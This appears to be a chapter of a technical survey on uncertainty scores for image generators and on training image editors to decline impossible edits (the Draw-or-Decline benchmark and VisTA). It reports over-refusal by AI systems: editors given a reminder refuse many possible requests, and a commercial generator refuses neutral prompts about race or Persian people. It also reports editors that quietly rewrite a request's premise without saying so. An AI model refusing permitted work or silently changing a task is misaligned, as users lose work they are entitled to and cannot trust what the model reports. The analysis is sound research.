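The FID depends on both realism and variety, and discarding pictures can improve one while harming the other. Suppose real pictures have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 on the feature, and a flawed generator's pictures have an average of 1 and the same standard deviation. The generator's FID is 1. If discarding the doubtful pictures moves the average to 0.5 and reduces the standard deviation to 1.5, the FID falls to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. But if a generator already matches the real pictures, its FID is 0, and the same reduction in standard deviation raises it to 0.25, although the remaining pictures are as good as before.

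Precision and recall measure the two effects separately, with high precision indicating realistic pictures and high recall indicating varied ones. Each real picture is the center of a sphere in feature space that reaches to a nearby real picture, often the third nearest. Precision is the share of generated pictures that fall inside at least one of these spheres. Recall is the share of real pictures that fall inside at least one sphere drawn the same way around the generated pictures.

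### BayesDiff

If a model was trained on few images like the one it is generating, other weights would have fitted the training data about as well and might produce a different image. Bayesian methods represent this uncertainty with a probability distribution over the weights. Nobody can compute that distribution exactly for a network with hundreds of millions of weights, so researchers often use the Laplace approximation. It places a bell curve around each trained weight and sets the width from the curvature of the training loss. If a small change to a weight makes the loss rise steeply, the data determine that weight well and its curve is narrow. For a single weight, the variance is 1 divided by the curvature, so a curvature of 100 gives a variance of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.1.

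Kou, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *BayesDiff*, apply this to the last layer of a diffusion model's network and leave the other layers fixed. At each step, the network predicts the noise in the unfinished picture, and the distribution over the last layer gives a variance for every pixel of that prediction. BayesDiff then works out how this variance builds up in the picture. If one step computes

next picture = a × current picture − b × predicted noise + c × fresh noise,

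the variance of each pixel becomes

Var(next) = a² × Var(current) + b² × Var(predicted noise) − 2ab × Cov(current, predicted noise) + c².

Estimating the covariance takes the most computation, because the method draws ten or more variants of the unfinished picture and runs the network on each. A faster version does the calculation at only some of the steps, so drawing and scoring a picture takes at most twice as long as drawing it alone. The picture's uncertainty score is the sum of the final variances over all pixels.

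Kou and colleagues found that these scores roughly follow a normal distribution, and they suggest discarding every picture whose score is more than one standard deviation above the average. This removes about 16% of the pictures, regardless of the model's quality. In their main test, they generated 60,000 pictures and kept the 50,000 with the lowest scores. For UViT, a diffusion model that generates images of objects from the ImageNet categories, the FID fell from 7.24 for a random selection to 6.81. For ADM, an older model, it fell from 8.68 to 8.48 with one sampling method and from 9.77 to 9.67 with another.

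The pictures with the highest uncertainty scores tended to have cluttered backgrounds. Clutter is a poor sign of low quality, though Kou and colleagues treat it as one. Many pixels in a busy background can vary without making the picture wrong. Jazbec and colleagues found a good picture of a dog among those BayesDiff rated most uncertain, and pictures with visible flaws among those it rated least uncertain.

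Doubtful pictures can sometimes be repaired. Kou and colleagues returned to an intermediate step in generating a flawed picture, sampled new variants within the estimated uncertainty and finished generating those, and some came out without the flaw. However, people had picked the flawed pictures by eye, so the experiment did not test whether the uncertainty score could find them.

### Generative Uncertainty

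Jazbec and colleagues use the same approximation but compare finished pictures. Their method, Generative Uncertainty, works as follows:

1. Draw a picture from random noise with the original weights.
2. Sample five new versions of the last layer from the Laplace approximation.
3. Draw the picture again with each version, starting from the same noise.
4. Compute a CLIP embedding of every picture.
5. Measure the variance vᵢ of each number in the embedding across the pictures, and combine the variances into an entropy, H = ½ Σ ln(2πe(vᵢ + σ²)), where σ is a small constant.

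The entropy is high if small changes to the weights change what the picture shows. It can be negative, unlike the semantic entropy of text answers, but only the ranking of pictures matters here.

Reusing the noise avoids the problem of the ten napping cats, because different noise would produce different cats even from a perfect model. With the noise fixed, only the weights vary, so the score mostly reflects epistemic uncertainty. Using CLIP matters just as much, because when Jazbec and colleagues computed the score from pixels instead, it reacted to backgrounds as BayesDiff does.

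The distribution over weights is crude because it covers about 18,000 of UViT's 500 million weights, ignores any connection between them, and is estimated from 2% of the training images. But the method needs no retraining, and it also worked on a flow-matching model, where filtering lowered the FID from 11.80 to 10.48. The method depends on CLIP, which limits it to natural images, although a later section describes the same weight-sampling idea for molecules.

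### Keeping 10,000 of 12,000 pictures

Jazbec and colleagues compared several scores by generating 12,000 images, each of a randomly chosen ImageNet category, and keeping the 10,000 that ranked best on each score. They repeated this with three random seeds.

One competing measure was De Vita and Belagiannis's pixel-wise aleatoric uncertainty, which perturbs the unfinished picture at random and measures how much the network's predictions change. Two others, realism and rarity, compare a generated picture with real ones in Inception's feature space and do not use the model's uncertainty. Realism is high if the picture lies close to real pictures, relative to the distances between real pictures in that area, and rarity is high if it lies where real pictures are sparse.

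| Score used to select | UViT: FID | Precision | Recall | ADM: FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 9.46 | 60.9% | 73.8% | 11.31 | 58.9% | 70.7% |
| BayesDiff | 9.16 | 61.8% | 73.7% | 11.20 | 58.8% | 70.6% |
| Pixel-wise aleatoric | 9.20 | 61.8% | 73.5% | 11.39 | 58.8% | 70.7% |
| Generative Uncertainty | 7.89 | 64.1% | 71.9% | 10.14 | 61.3% | 69.6% |
| Realism | 8.24 | 70.3% | 69.1% | 9.76 | 68.0% | 66.3% |
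| Rarity | 8.37 | 67.2% | 67.8% | 10.09 | 65.0% | 67.7% |
| Generative Uncertainty plus realism | 7.60 | 68.3% | 69.8% | 9.54 | 66.4% | 67.0% |

Generative Uncertainty clearly beat both pixel-based methods, which were barely better than choosing images at random. It had a lower (better) FID than realism on UViT but a higher one on ADM, and realism had much better precision on both. Part of realism's lead in precision is expected, because realism and precision both depend on how close an image is to real ones. Even so, realism is the better first choice for a developer who has real reference images, because it requires no extra generation.

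Precision is the share of generated pictures that lie inside the spheres around real pictures, so it can also be used to estimate how many unrealistic pictures each score discarded. Before any were discarded, precision was 60.9%, so about 4,690 of the 12,000 UViT pictures lay outside the spheres. Discarding 2,000 pictures at random would remove about 780 of these, while Generative Uncertainty removed about 1,100 and realism about 1,720. By this measure, 45% of the pictures that Generative Uncertainty discarded were realistic, and about 3,590 of the pictures it kept were not.

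Generative Uncertainty detects different faults from realism and rarity. Its rank correlation is only −0.27 with realism and 0.38 with rarity, while realism and rarity rank the images in almost opposite orders (a correlation of −0.85). Ranking images by the sum of their Generative Uncertainty and realism ranks gave a lower FID than using either score alone.

Jazbec and colleagues also tried scoring each finished picture by ADM's own likelihood, which takes extra computation to estimate. Keeping the most likely pictures raised the FID to 11.86, worse than choosing at random, because simple pictures with clean backgrounds tend to get higher likelihoods.

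Generative Uncertainty takes 50 runs of the network to draw a picture and another 250 to redraw it five times. A lighter version redraws the picture once, in 25 steps, and measures how far it moves. On ADM this gave an FID of 10.36, compared with 10.14 for the full method and 11.31 for random choice, so it kept most of the benefit with a tenth of the extra computation. The paper does not report results for the lighter version on UViT.

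Filtering also reduces variety, as the lower recall shows. Average uncertainty differs between ImageNet categories, so a single ranking discards more pictures from the categories with higher uncertainty. In a service with a single cut-off, people who ask for those subjects would get fewer pictures. Ranking pictures within each category would keep the mix constant but would retain more doubtful pictures in difficult categories.

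### Comparing a caption with the prompt

Unlike these scores, PUNC (Franchi et al., presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2025) measures how well a picture matches its written prompt. After the generator creates a picture from the prompt, a vision-language model (Molmo in the main experiments) writes a caption for it, and a text-similarity measure compares the caption with the prompt. Low similarity means high uncertainty.

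The comparison uses another kind of precision and recall, computed on the words of a single prompt and caption. Suppose the prompt asks for a red bicycle against a wall, and the caption mentions a bicycle, a wall, a dog and a lamp. The caption includes two of the three requested items (red, bicycle, wall), so recall is 2/3. Two of its four items were in the prompt, so precision is 1/2. Franchi and colleagues take low recall as a sign of epistemic uncertainty, since the model left out something it may not have learned to draw. They take low precision as a sign of aleatoric uncertainty, since a vague prompt leaves the model to fill in details.

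The tests of PUNC used four text-to-image models, including Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL. The ordinary prompts were detailed descriptions of ImageNet photographs. The others described unusual subjects, such as microscope images, or were deliberately vague or misspelled. The table gives the average AUROC for separating each group from the ordinary prompts. The first three rows use recall as the score, and the last two use precision. ROUGE matches exact words, and BERTScore compares embeddings of the text. The last column shows a simpler method, which generates two images from the same prompt and measures how much their pixels differ.

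| Prompts | PUNC with ROUGE | PUNC with BERTScore | Two pictures compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microscope images | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.47 |
| Aerial and satellite images | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| Textures | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Vague | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Misspelled | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.49 |

Comparing two pictures, which is the closest equivalent to sampling a language model twice, performed about as well as chance or worse. For aerial and microscope images, pairs from the unfamiliar prompts were often more alike than pairs from the ordinary ones. PUNC did much better on both kinds of image. On textures, PUNC was little better than chance, while an older image-based method reached 0.73. Franchi and colleagues suggest that the models may have seen textures in training.

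The perfect score on vague prompts is less impressive than it looks, because PUNC may simply be detecting short prompts. These prompts contain little more than "An image of" and the name of an object, so almost any full caption adds words, and precision would be low even for an excellent picture. For misspelled prompts, whether PUNC worked at all depended on the similarity measure.

All these tests measure how well scores separate groups of prompts, rather than good pictures from bad ones. The AUROC does not reflect whether a model drew a microscope image correctly or botched an ordinary photograph. PUNC also depends on the captioning model. If that model does not recognise Kishida Fumio, it may describe a faithful portrait as a man in a suit, which will lower recall. In Franchi and colleagues' procedure, the captioning model receives the prompt as well as the picture, so it might also repeat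 a name that the picture does not justify. It would be better to withhold the prompt at that step.

PUNC is practical because it scores the picture the user will receive, needs only one picture and one caption, and works with any generator. It could be extended from counting words to using specific questions about the picture, such as whether a bicycle is red.

### UA-Flow

A generator can also learn to estimate its own error. Han, Lao Beyer and Karaman (2026), in *Flow Matching with Uncertainty Quantification and Guidance*, add a second output to a flow-matching network. The first output is the usual direction in which to move each part of the picture, and the second is σ, the expected size of the error in that direction. For each element of the picture, the training penalty is

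(error)² / (2σ²) + ln σ.

Understating σ makes the first term large, and overstating it makes the second term large. For an error of 0.5, the penalty is −0.19 if σ = 0.5, 0.13 if σ = 1 and 10.2 if σ = 0.1. The average penalty is lowest when σ² equals the average squared error, so this is a proper scoring rule for the predicted spread.

The network learns from directions towards individual training pictures. Near the start of the path, when the picture is almost pure noise, many training pictures are still possible, so even a perfect network would miss most of these targets. Counting the misses as error would confuse legitimate variety with a lack of knowledge. The method, UA-Flow, therefore subtracts an estimate of this variety, computed from the other pictures in the training batch. In the first tenth of the path, this roughly halves the average predicted uncertainty on ImageNet, from 0.65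 to 0.31. Even with 1,024 pictures in a batch, the estimate captures only 78% of the full correction in that part of the path, so some variety still counts as uncertainty. Later in the path the correction is very small.

To score a finished picture, UA-Flow adds up the predicted errors along the path. For a step of length Δt, the rule is

Var(next) ≈ Var(current) + (σ × Δt)² + 2Δt × Cov(current, direction).

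The last term accounts for how errors grow or shrink as the network processes the results of its earlier errors. The method estimates this term by changing the picture slightly in a random pattern and measuring how the network's output changes. The method produces a map of uncertainty over the picture. To filter images, Han and colleagues average only the most uncertain 10% of the map, so that a large plain background does not hide a badly drawn face.

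UA-Flow needs extra training but adds little computation when generating images. On ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels, generating and scoring an image took 1.25 times the computation of generating it alone, compared with 2.2 times for BayesDiff and 6.8 times for Generative Uncertainty. The researchers adapted both older methods to flow matching for this comparison.

For the filtering test, they generated 100,000 images with each model and discarded the most uncertain 10%, 20% and so on, up to 50%. On ImageNet, precision rose, recall fell and the FID improved. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, precision also rose and recall fell, but the FID got worse as they discarded more. The CIFAR-10 model was already good, with an FID of about 2, so the loss of variety outweighed the gain in realism, as in the one-feature example. Kou and colleagues had seen a similar reversal on CelebA, a collection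 of celebrity faces.

UA-Flow's maps also identify parts of a picture that differ from real ones. Han and colleagues cut the ImageNet pictures into small patches and measured how far each patch was from the nearest real patches. The rank correlation between uncertainty and distance was 0.54 for UA-Flow and 0.18 for BayesDiff. It was −0.47 for the pixel-wise aleatoric measure, so that method tended to give higher uncertainty to more typical patches.

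To rank whole pictures, Han and colleagues drew several versions of each one from the predicted spread and measured the variance of their CLIP embeddings. This variant used about a quarter as much computation as Generative Uncertainty, and its FID was lower on ImageNet but higher on CIFAR-10.

A high uncertainty score often means only that an image is unusual. Among 1,000 generated images of hens, the 25 with the lowest uncertainty were mostly close-ups of the head and upper body against simple backgrounds. The 25 with the highest uncertainty had more distortions but also more varied poses and settings. Discarding the most uncertain images would therefore be more likely to remove a good picture of a hen in a crowded market than a good portrait of one.

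### A formula for one-step models

Some newer flow-matching models turn noise into a picture in a single step, which leaves no path along which to accumulate errors. *Uncertainty in a Single Pass* (Lv, Xing and colleagues, 2026) derives an uncertainty measure for these models from the learned directions alone, with no extra training.

Their starting point is a picture partway between noise and a finished image. Many clean pictures could have produced it, and their average is the network's best guess. If a tiny change in the noisy picture moves the best guess a lot, the evidence does not settle which clean picture is the right one. If the best guess hardly moves, the evidence is clear. For a single pixel, the exact relation is

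variance of the clean value = ((1 − t)² / t) × [1 + (1 − t) × slope],

where t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (finished picture) and the slope is how fast the learned direction changes with the pixel's value. Suppose clean values and noise both have a variance of 1. At the halfway point, t = 0.5, the slope is 0 and the formula gives 0.5, so seeing the noisy value has removed half of the original variance. For a full picture, the method estimates the slope of every pixel from 64 random nudges.

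Lv and colleagues tested the formula by adding noise to real CIFAR-10 photographs, having a one-step model called MeanFlow reconstruct them, and comparing the estimated uncertainty with the actual errors. With noise at t = 0.5, the rank correlation across pictures was 0.86, compared with 0.73 for a version of UA-Flow trained on the same model. The correlations across pixels within a picture were much lower, at 0.36 for the formula and 0.35 for the UA-Flow version. The formula took about 9 seconds per picture, while the UA-Flow version took 0.02 seconds but first needed 15 hours of training.

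These results do not apply to pictures generated from pure noise. Pure noise contains no information about any particular picture, so at t = 0 the correct variance is that of the whole training collection, the same for every output. Lv and colleagues acknowledge this limit and apply the formula at t = 0.01 instead. There the first factor is about 98, so an error of 0.01 in the slope shifts the result by about 0.97, almost all the variance in the one-pixel example. The result can also be negative, in which case they set the overall score to zero. Their experiments used noise levels between t = 0.3 and t = 0.9 and included no filtering test, so they support the formula as a measure of reconstruction error but not yet as a way to score new pictures.

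### From filtering to abstention

The filtering tests measure the quality of a set of pictures, and a better set does not guarantee that a given picture is right. Under precision, a picture counts as a success if it lies near any real picture, whatever the user asked for. A flawless picture of a terrier would count even if the user had requested a black swan, and so would a polished picture of an invented Expo mascot if it resembled real mascots closely enough.

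The tests also discard a fixed share of pictures (a sixth, 16%, or steps from 10 to 50%) rather than setting a cut-off for abstaining. This suits someone preparing training data, who can generate more pictures to replace the rejects. The operator of a service that answers individual requests needs to know how often a picture with a given score is wrong. If one counted every UViT picture outside the real spheres as wrong, Generative Uncertainty would lower selective risk from 39% to 36% at 83% coverage, a small gain for six times the computation.

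Han and colleagues applied UA-Flow to Push-T, a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into position and each attempt has a clear result. They stopped an attempt when the uncertainty of the planned movements exceeded a cut-off. Without a cut-off, 62.7% of 1,000 attempts succeeded. The scores in the table use the payoffs from the section on cut-offs, with 1 point for a success, 0 for stopping and −L for a failure.

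| Cut-off on uncertainty | Coverage | Selective risk | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 37% | 254 | −492 |
| 0.0025 | 37% | 22% | 205 | 39 |
| 0.001 | 12% | 9% | 100 | 78 |

The robot should attempt everything if a failure does as much harm as a success does good. If the harm is three times the benefit, the strictest cut-off is best, even though it prevents about 516 attempts that would have succeeded.

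A developer could do the same for pictures by having people grade how well a few hundred outputs match their prompts, then searching for the best cut-off. Without such grades, there is no evidence that a developer can use any of these image scores to decide when to withhold a picture.

The right response to a doubtful picture also depends on what the score measures. Generative Uncertainty scores a picture made from one sample of noise, so generating another from new noise may fix the problem. If every picture for a request scores poorly, the model probably has trouble with the subject, and the system should decline or look the subject up. Jazbec and colleagues note that averaging their score over many pictures of a category gives an uncertainty score for the whole category. Low recall in PUNC also suggests a problem with the subject if it persists across several pictures. A system could avoid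 generating unusable pictures by declining beforehand, as the next section describes for image editors.

### Restored images and pixel intervals

Image restoration is different because a true image exists. To test software that sharpens blurred photographs or removes noise from scans, a researcher can damage a clean original, have the software restore it, and measure the error at every pixel. The researcher can also check a confidence statement such as "this pixel's brightness is between 0.4 and 0.6" against the original.

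Han and colleagues used this idea to check UA-Flow's calibration. They added noise to real ImageNet pictures, had the model restore them, and tested whether 95% intervals around the restored values contained the true ones. These values describe a compressed version of the picture, not its pixels. Their Brier scores imply that the intervals contained the true value about 47% of the time with noise at t = 0.5, and 89% with less noise, at t = 0.9. BayesDiff's intervals contained almost none of the true values at either level. After the researchers adjusted the interval widths using 500 other pictures, both methods came close to 95%.

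Conformal prediction turns this kind of adjustment into a guarantee. *Image-to-Image Regression with Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos, Kohli and colleagues, 2022) applies it to pixels. In outline, a network restores a damaged image and estimates a rough interval for each pixel. The developer then multiplies all the interval widths by a number λ, choosing the smallest λ for which enough true pixel values fall inside the intervals on held-out pairs of damaged and true images. With a 90% target and 500 calibration images, "enough" means an average of 0.9 × 501/500, or 90.2%, by the same rule as in Conf-Gen. For a new image from the same source, the intervals then contain at least 90% of the true pixel values on average. Teneggi and colleagues (2023) extended this approach to diffusion models, and Belhasin and colleagues (2023) took account of the correlation between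 pixels.

The average over pixels can hide the errors that matter most. A 128 × 128 brain scan has 16,384 pixels, so a 90% guarantee allows about 1,638 misses, enough to cover a 40 × 40 square that could contain a small tumour. In medical use, it would be safer to calibrate on the region the doctor will examine and withhold the restored image when the intervals there are too wide to support a diagnosis.

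## Training image editors to decline impossible requests

An image editor changes a picture according to an instruction, but some instructions are impossible to follow. For example, if a picture shows only one pond, no edit can correctly dry out "the third pond from the left". An editor could detect this before generating an image, whereas the scores in the last section require a finished one.

In *Visual Abstention in Unified Multimodal Models*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether editors notice such requests and trained one that usually does. They studied unified multimodal models, which use a single network to read the picture and the instruction, write out the reasoning and then draw the result.

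### What counts as declining

A request sets constraints on the result, including what must change and what must stay the same. Shi and colleagues call a request impossible if no image would satisfy all of its constraints. Coating a car's rear spoiler is impossible if the car has no spoiler, because the editor would have to add one, which would change the car's shape. Without the rule against changing anything else, an editor could satisfy most such requests by adding whatever was missing.

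A response counts as visual abstention if it states that the request is impossible, meaning that no valid result exists, and includes no image. Returning the original picture does not count, nor does saying that the task is difficult or that the model is unable to do it. A response can still count if its explanation of why the request is impossible is wrong.

### The Draw-or-Decline benchmark

The Draw-or-Decline test has 1,050 pairs of requests, 150 in each of seven categories. Each pair contains a possible request and a closely matched impossible one, which makes it harder for a model to score well by reacting to superficial features.

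Six categories cover everyday scenes, such as changing an object's material, moving objects or showing the effects of time. Both requests in a pair use the same picture with different instructions. The synthetic pictures and the possible instructions come from an existing benchmark. Two AI models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi-K3, proposed the impossible instructions, and both had to agree that no valid edit existed. Three people then reviewed the selected requests and replaced four.

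In the seventh category, mazes, the instruction stays the same and the picture changes. The model must draw a red line from start to end through white cells without crossing walls. Each solvable maze has exactly one path. To make a maze unsolvable, the researchers turned one cell on that path into a wall, at least four moves from either end. A program that explores every reachable cell confirmed which mazes had a solution. *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025) describes a similar method for language models. The method blocks a solvable maze, discards it if a detour remains, and trains the model with reinforcement learning to detect the blocked ones.

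Editing success is the share of feasible requests for which the model makes the requested change and leaves the rest of the picture alone. Refusal success is the share of impossible requests that the model declines. A model that always edits or always declines scores 0% on one of the two measures.

Some of the models always produce an image, even after writing that the request is impossible, so Shi and colleagues gave credit for a written refusal even if an image followed. Kimi-K3 graded the responses and agreed with the majority of three human graders on 98.5% of 200 refusal judgments and 97.0% of 200 editing judgments.

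### Results for eight editors

The table shows how eight open models did with the ordinary instructions, and then with a reminder, added to every request, to say so if no solution existed.

| Model | Possible edits completed | Impossible requests refused | With reminder: possible edits completed | Impossible requests refused | Possible requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniREdit-BAGEL | 68.4% | 0.4% | 68.3% | 5.2% | 0.1% |
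| SenseNova-U1.0 | 64.0% | 0.5% | 63.9% | 16.9% | 5.2% |
| UniReason | 52.8% | 0.1% | 51.9% | 7.0% | 0.4% |
| Uni-CoT | 42.1% | 0.0% | 39.7% | 40.4% | 25.0% |
| BAGEL | 36.8% | 0.0% | 34.7% | 55.0% | 28.9% |
| InternVL-U | 32.0% | 0.2% | 28.3% | 28.1% | 17.6% |
| BAGEL-Canvas | 9.8% | 0.0% | 2.9% | 16.0% | 21.3% |
| ThinkMorph | 8.0% | 1.7% | 5.2% | 57.5% | 35.6% |

Without the reminder, the models almost never refused, even under the lenient scoring. The best editor, UniREdit-BAGEL, completed 68.4% of the possible edits and refused 0.4% of the impossible ones. It solved about half of the solvable mazes but drew a path in every unsolvable one.

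Shi and colleagues did not test commercial editors. Some commercial image generators withhold images, but often because of the topic. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of stereotypes in generated images, found that Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of requests overall and 44.0% of those about race. Nano Banana 2 refused some prompts on all three attempts, including a neutral one about the social and cultural outlook of Persian people. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 returned no image for only 0.3% of requests.

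### How the models reason about impossible requests

To find out why the editors kept drawing, two people read the reasoning that five of the models wrote for all 1,050 impossible requests. They sorted the responses into four groups, shown here with the pond example and the shares for UniREdit-BAGEL:

- **Refusal (0.3%).** The model concludes that there is no third pond and that no valid edit exists.
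- **Acknowledge then comply (2.9%).** The model writes that the third pond is missing but still plans an edit, for instance by adding more ponds first.
- **Premise rewriting (21.3%).** The model plans to dry out the only pond and doesn't mention that it has changed the task.
- **Premise acceptance (75.5%).** The model plans the edit as if there were three ponds.

For all five models, at least 96.8% of responses fell into the last two groups. The models accepted the premise in different ways. In more than half of their responses, BAGEL and Uni-CoT never checked the picture. UniREdit-BAGEL and UniReason described things that weren't in the picture in about half of theirs. SenseNova-U1.0 mostly rewrote the request, often by dropping the part it could not satisfy.

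The models' reasoning rarely mentioned a conflict, so software that blocked the drawing whenever it did would have stopped only about 3% of UniREdit-BAGEL's impossible edits.

### Reminding the model that it may refuse

The reminder increased refusals in every model, but the models that refused the most impossible requests also refused many possible ones. BAGEL refused 55.0% of the impossible requests and 28.9% of the possible ones. BAGEL-Canvas refused possible requests more often than impossible ones.

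Shi and colleagues' conclusion that the reminder trades editing accuracy for refusals holds for the weaker editors. The two best editors lost only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy, or about one request each, but the reminder had too little effect on them. UniREdit-BAGEL still attempted about 95% of the impossible edits.

The editing scores also understate the harm from false refusals, because a model that wrongly called an edit impossible but then drew it correctly still got credit. If a written refusal had stopped the drawing, some of those edits would have counted as failures.

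### Putting a separate model in front

The researchers also tried dividing the work between two models. A vision-language model, which takes images as input but does not generate them, wrote a new instruction from the picture and the request. An image editor, Qwen-Image-Edit, then generated the result from that instruction.

Without the reminder, the largest vision-language model, Qwen3.5-122B, identified 38.6% of the impossible requests, and the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B identified 53.9%, but neither could stop the editor from drawing a picture. With the reminder, the vision-language model could end the process before the editor drew anything. Qwen3.5-122B then refused 83.6% of the impossible requests but also 27.8% of the possible ones, and the share of possible edits completed fell from 67.1% to 48.9%. Qwen3-VL-8B refused 57.8% of the possible requests.

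Shi and colleagues read these results as evidence against splitting the work. However, without a reminder, Qwen3-VL-8B called only 1.0% of possible requests impossible, so it was usually right when it called a request impossible. A developer could have another program read the model's reasoning and block the drawing whenever the model concludes that the request is impossible. On the benchmark's figures, that would stop about half of the impossible edits with few false refusals and no training. The system would still complete only about 61% of the possible edits, fewer than UniREdit-BAGEL.

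### Paired training

The researchers' method, VisTA, trains the editor on matched pairs like those in the test. Every training response begins with written reasoning. When the request is possible, the reasoning is a plan for the edit, followed by the correct picture. An impossible request gets no picture, only an explanation of which requirement can't be met, ending with a short text marker that means "abstain".

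Training minimises the loss

(1/N_text) × Σ (text loss) + λ × (1/N_image) × Σ F × (image loss),

where the sums run over the examples in a batch, N_text and N_image are the numbers of text and image tokens the model learns from in the batch, and λ is 1. F is 1 for a possible request and 0 for an impossible one, so impossible requests teach the model what to write but never what to draw.

The text loss is −ln p for each token, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. For a token of the abstain marker, the loss is 4.6 if the model gives it a probability of 1%, and 0.11 at 90%. The image loss is the error in the model's flow-matching directions. Since N_image counts only pictures that are present, adding impossible requests to a batch doesn't dilute the image loss.

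VisTA resembles R-Tuning, which trains language models to say "I don't know". But R-Tuning's labels depend on what the model could answer before training, while VisTA's depend only on whether a valid picture exists.

The training set had 38,224 pairs, 5,200 of them mazes, and half of the examples included the reminder. Training started from UniREdit-BAGEL and took about 7 hours on eight GPUs. The table compares the results without a reminder. The control was trained only on the possible edits from the same pairs, and the last row shows results with generic refusals in place of specific explanations for impossible requests.

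| Model | Possible edits completed | Impossible requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| UniREdit-BAGEL (before training) | 68.4% | 0.4% |
| Control: possible edits only | 72.0% | 0.3% |
| VisTA | 74.3% | 93.0% |
| VisTA with generic refusals | 66.3% | 80.1% |

VisTA falsely refused only 0.8% of the possible requests. In 91.8% of its responses to impossible requests, it refused and gave the correct reason.

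The control shows that practice at editing does not teach a model to refuse. That practice does account for part of the improvement in editing, since the control gained 3.6 points and VisTA gained 5.9. The control saw twice as many possible edits during training because its batches contained no impossible requests. VisTA's remaining lead is 24 of the 1,050 possible requests. Because each model was trained only once, Shi and colleagues take this as evidence that learning to refuse doesn't harm editing, not that it helps.

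Nearly all of the improvement in editing came from mazes, where the share solved rose from 51.3% to 88.0%. In the other six categories together, VisTA completed 72.0% of the possible edits, compared with 71.2% before training.

Explanations mattered most for mazes. The version trained with generic refusals declined only 41.3% of the unsolvable mazes, compared with 96.0% for VisTA. In the other categories, it declined 86.6% of impossible requests, compared with 92.4% for VisTA. A model has to trace the path to know that a maze is blocked, and written reasoning lets it do so.

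### Does refusal carry over to new kinds of request?

Shi and colleagues left one of their seven categories out of training and then tested the model on it. A model trained without mazes still refused 94.0% of unsolvable mazes. Another, trained without the category about objects set in motion, refused 90.7% of the impossible requests in that category, almost the same as the 91.3% refused by the model trained on all seven. Shi and colleagues report no tests outside these categories.

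This is encouraging, but the paper doesn't report false refusals for the left-out categories. The model never trained on mazes solved only 48.0% of the solvable ones. If many of the other 52% were refusals, the model had partly learned to refuse mazes in general, but if they were wrong drawings, it was better at recognising blocked mazes than at solving open ones.

For the everyday scenes, AI models wrote the impossible instructions, while the possible ones came from an existing collection, so VisTA may have learned to associate certain wording, such as "the second glass from the right", with impossibility. It could not have done this with the mazes, because both requests in a pair have identical wording. A direct test for the everyday scenes would give VisTA the same instruction with a picture that does contain two glasses. The researchers made sure that each impossible instruction could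 be carried out on some other picture, but they report no such test.

### When few requests are impossible

Half of the benchmark's requests are impossible, but the share is probably much smaller in ordinary use, so false refusals matter more there. If 50 of 1,000 requests were impossible, BAGEL with the reminder would refuse about 28 of those 50 (55.0%) and about 275 of the other 950 (28.9%), so more than nine in ten of its refusals would be mistakes.

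| System | Impossible requests refused (of 50) | Possible requests refused (of 950) | Share of refusals that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL with reminder | 28 | 275 | 9% |
| Qwen3.5-122B in front, with reminder | 42 | 264 | 14% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B in front, no reminder, drawing blocked | 27 | 10 | 74% |
| VisTA | 47 | 8 | 86% |

The third row assumes that the blocking program suggested above is in use. The program would catch about as many impossible requests as BAGEL does with the reminder, but would wrongly refuse about 10 possible requests instead of 275.

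If only 10 of the 1,000 requests were impossible, VisTA would refuse about 9 of those and 8 of the possible ones, so almost half of its refusals would be mistakes. This error rate may still be acceptable, because few users would be affected and each would get an explanation they could dispute. A developer should estimate the share of impossible requests from real use before choosing a method.

### Impossible requests and uncertain models

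VisTA learns whether a request is possible at all, not whether the model itself is likely to succeed. Of the 950 possible requests in the example, it completes about 706, refuses 8 and gets about 236 wrong without warning. It also draws pictures for about 3 of the impossible requests. In total, about 240 of the 946 pictures it delivers are wrong, a selective risk of about 25%.

Before training, the same editor would have produced 1,000 pictures, about 350 of them wrong. VisTA is clearly better, but most of its errors are failed attempts at possible edits. If each wrong picture loses L points, VisTA scores 706 − 240L. Once a wrong picture does about three times as much harm as a correct one does good, users would be better off with an editor that always declines.

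The benchmark does not reward fixing this. When a request is possible, a model that expresses doubt scores no higher than one that returns a wrong picture, which is the flaw Kalai and colleagues criticised in language-model tests.

Reducing these errors requires estimating how likely the model is to succeed. That estimate might come from a filter trained on graded edits or from the image scores in the last section, though Shi and colleagues tried neither.

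### Leaving the picture unchanged

*SpotEdit* (Ghazanfari, Lin and colleagues, 2025) treats returning the input picture unchanged as the correct response to an impossible edit. Some of its requests ask the editor to replace an object in one picture with an object from another, but one of the objects is missing. When the missing object was the one to be replaced, GPT-4o failed on 81.2% of the synthetic pictures and 91.7% of the real ones. BAGEL failed on 61.5% and 56.0%. GPT-4o is an old model, but these results suggest that the problem extends beyond small open editors.

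*CAMILA* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) handles requests that combine several instructions. It classifies each instruction as possible or impossible, with 90.2% accuracy on the paper's mixed test set, and applies only the possible ones. For example, if a user asks for a vase on the table and a yellow sweatshirt on the man, but the image has no table, it makes only the sweatshirt edit. This is more useful than refusing the whole request, but the editor should also report to the user which part it skipped.

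Checking the result can catch some failed edits that checking the request would miss. *ConserveEdit* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that runs an existing editor several times and accepts only a result that passes separate tests for progress on the requested change, damage to protected content and image quality. If no result passes, the program returns the original picture.

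The program also abstains if it can't reliably locate the object to edit. To test this, it slightly shifts the box around the detected object four times and checks whether the resulting outlines still agree. This measures uncertainty in a way similar to comparing several answers from a language model.

Testing progress and damage separately helped with edits next to faces or text. Simply restricting the editor to an automatically chosen region still damaged a face or text in 48% of cases, while the full program did so in 2%. The full program made a successful edit within its limits in 53% of cases, compared with 23% for a version that combined progress and damage into one score and mostly abstained. This protection leaves many requests unfulfilled, and an edit that passes the tests can still differ from what the user meant.

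### Asking the user

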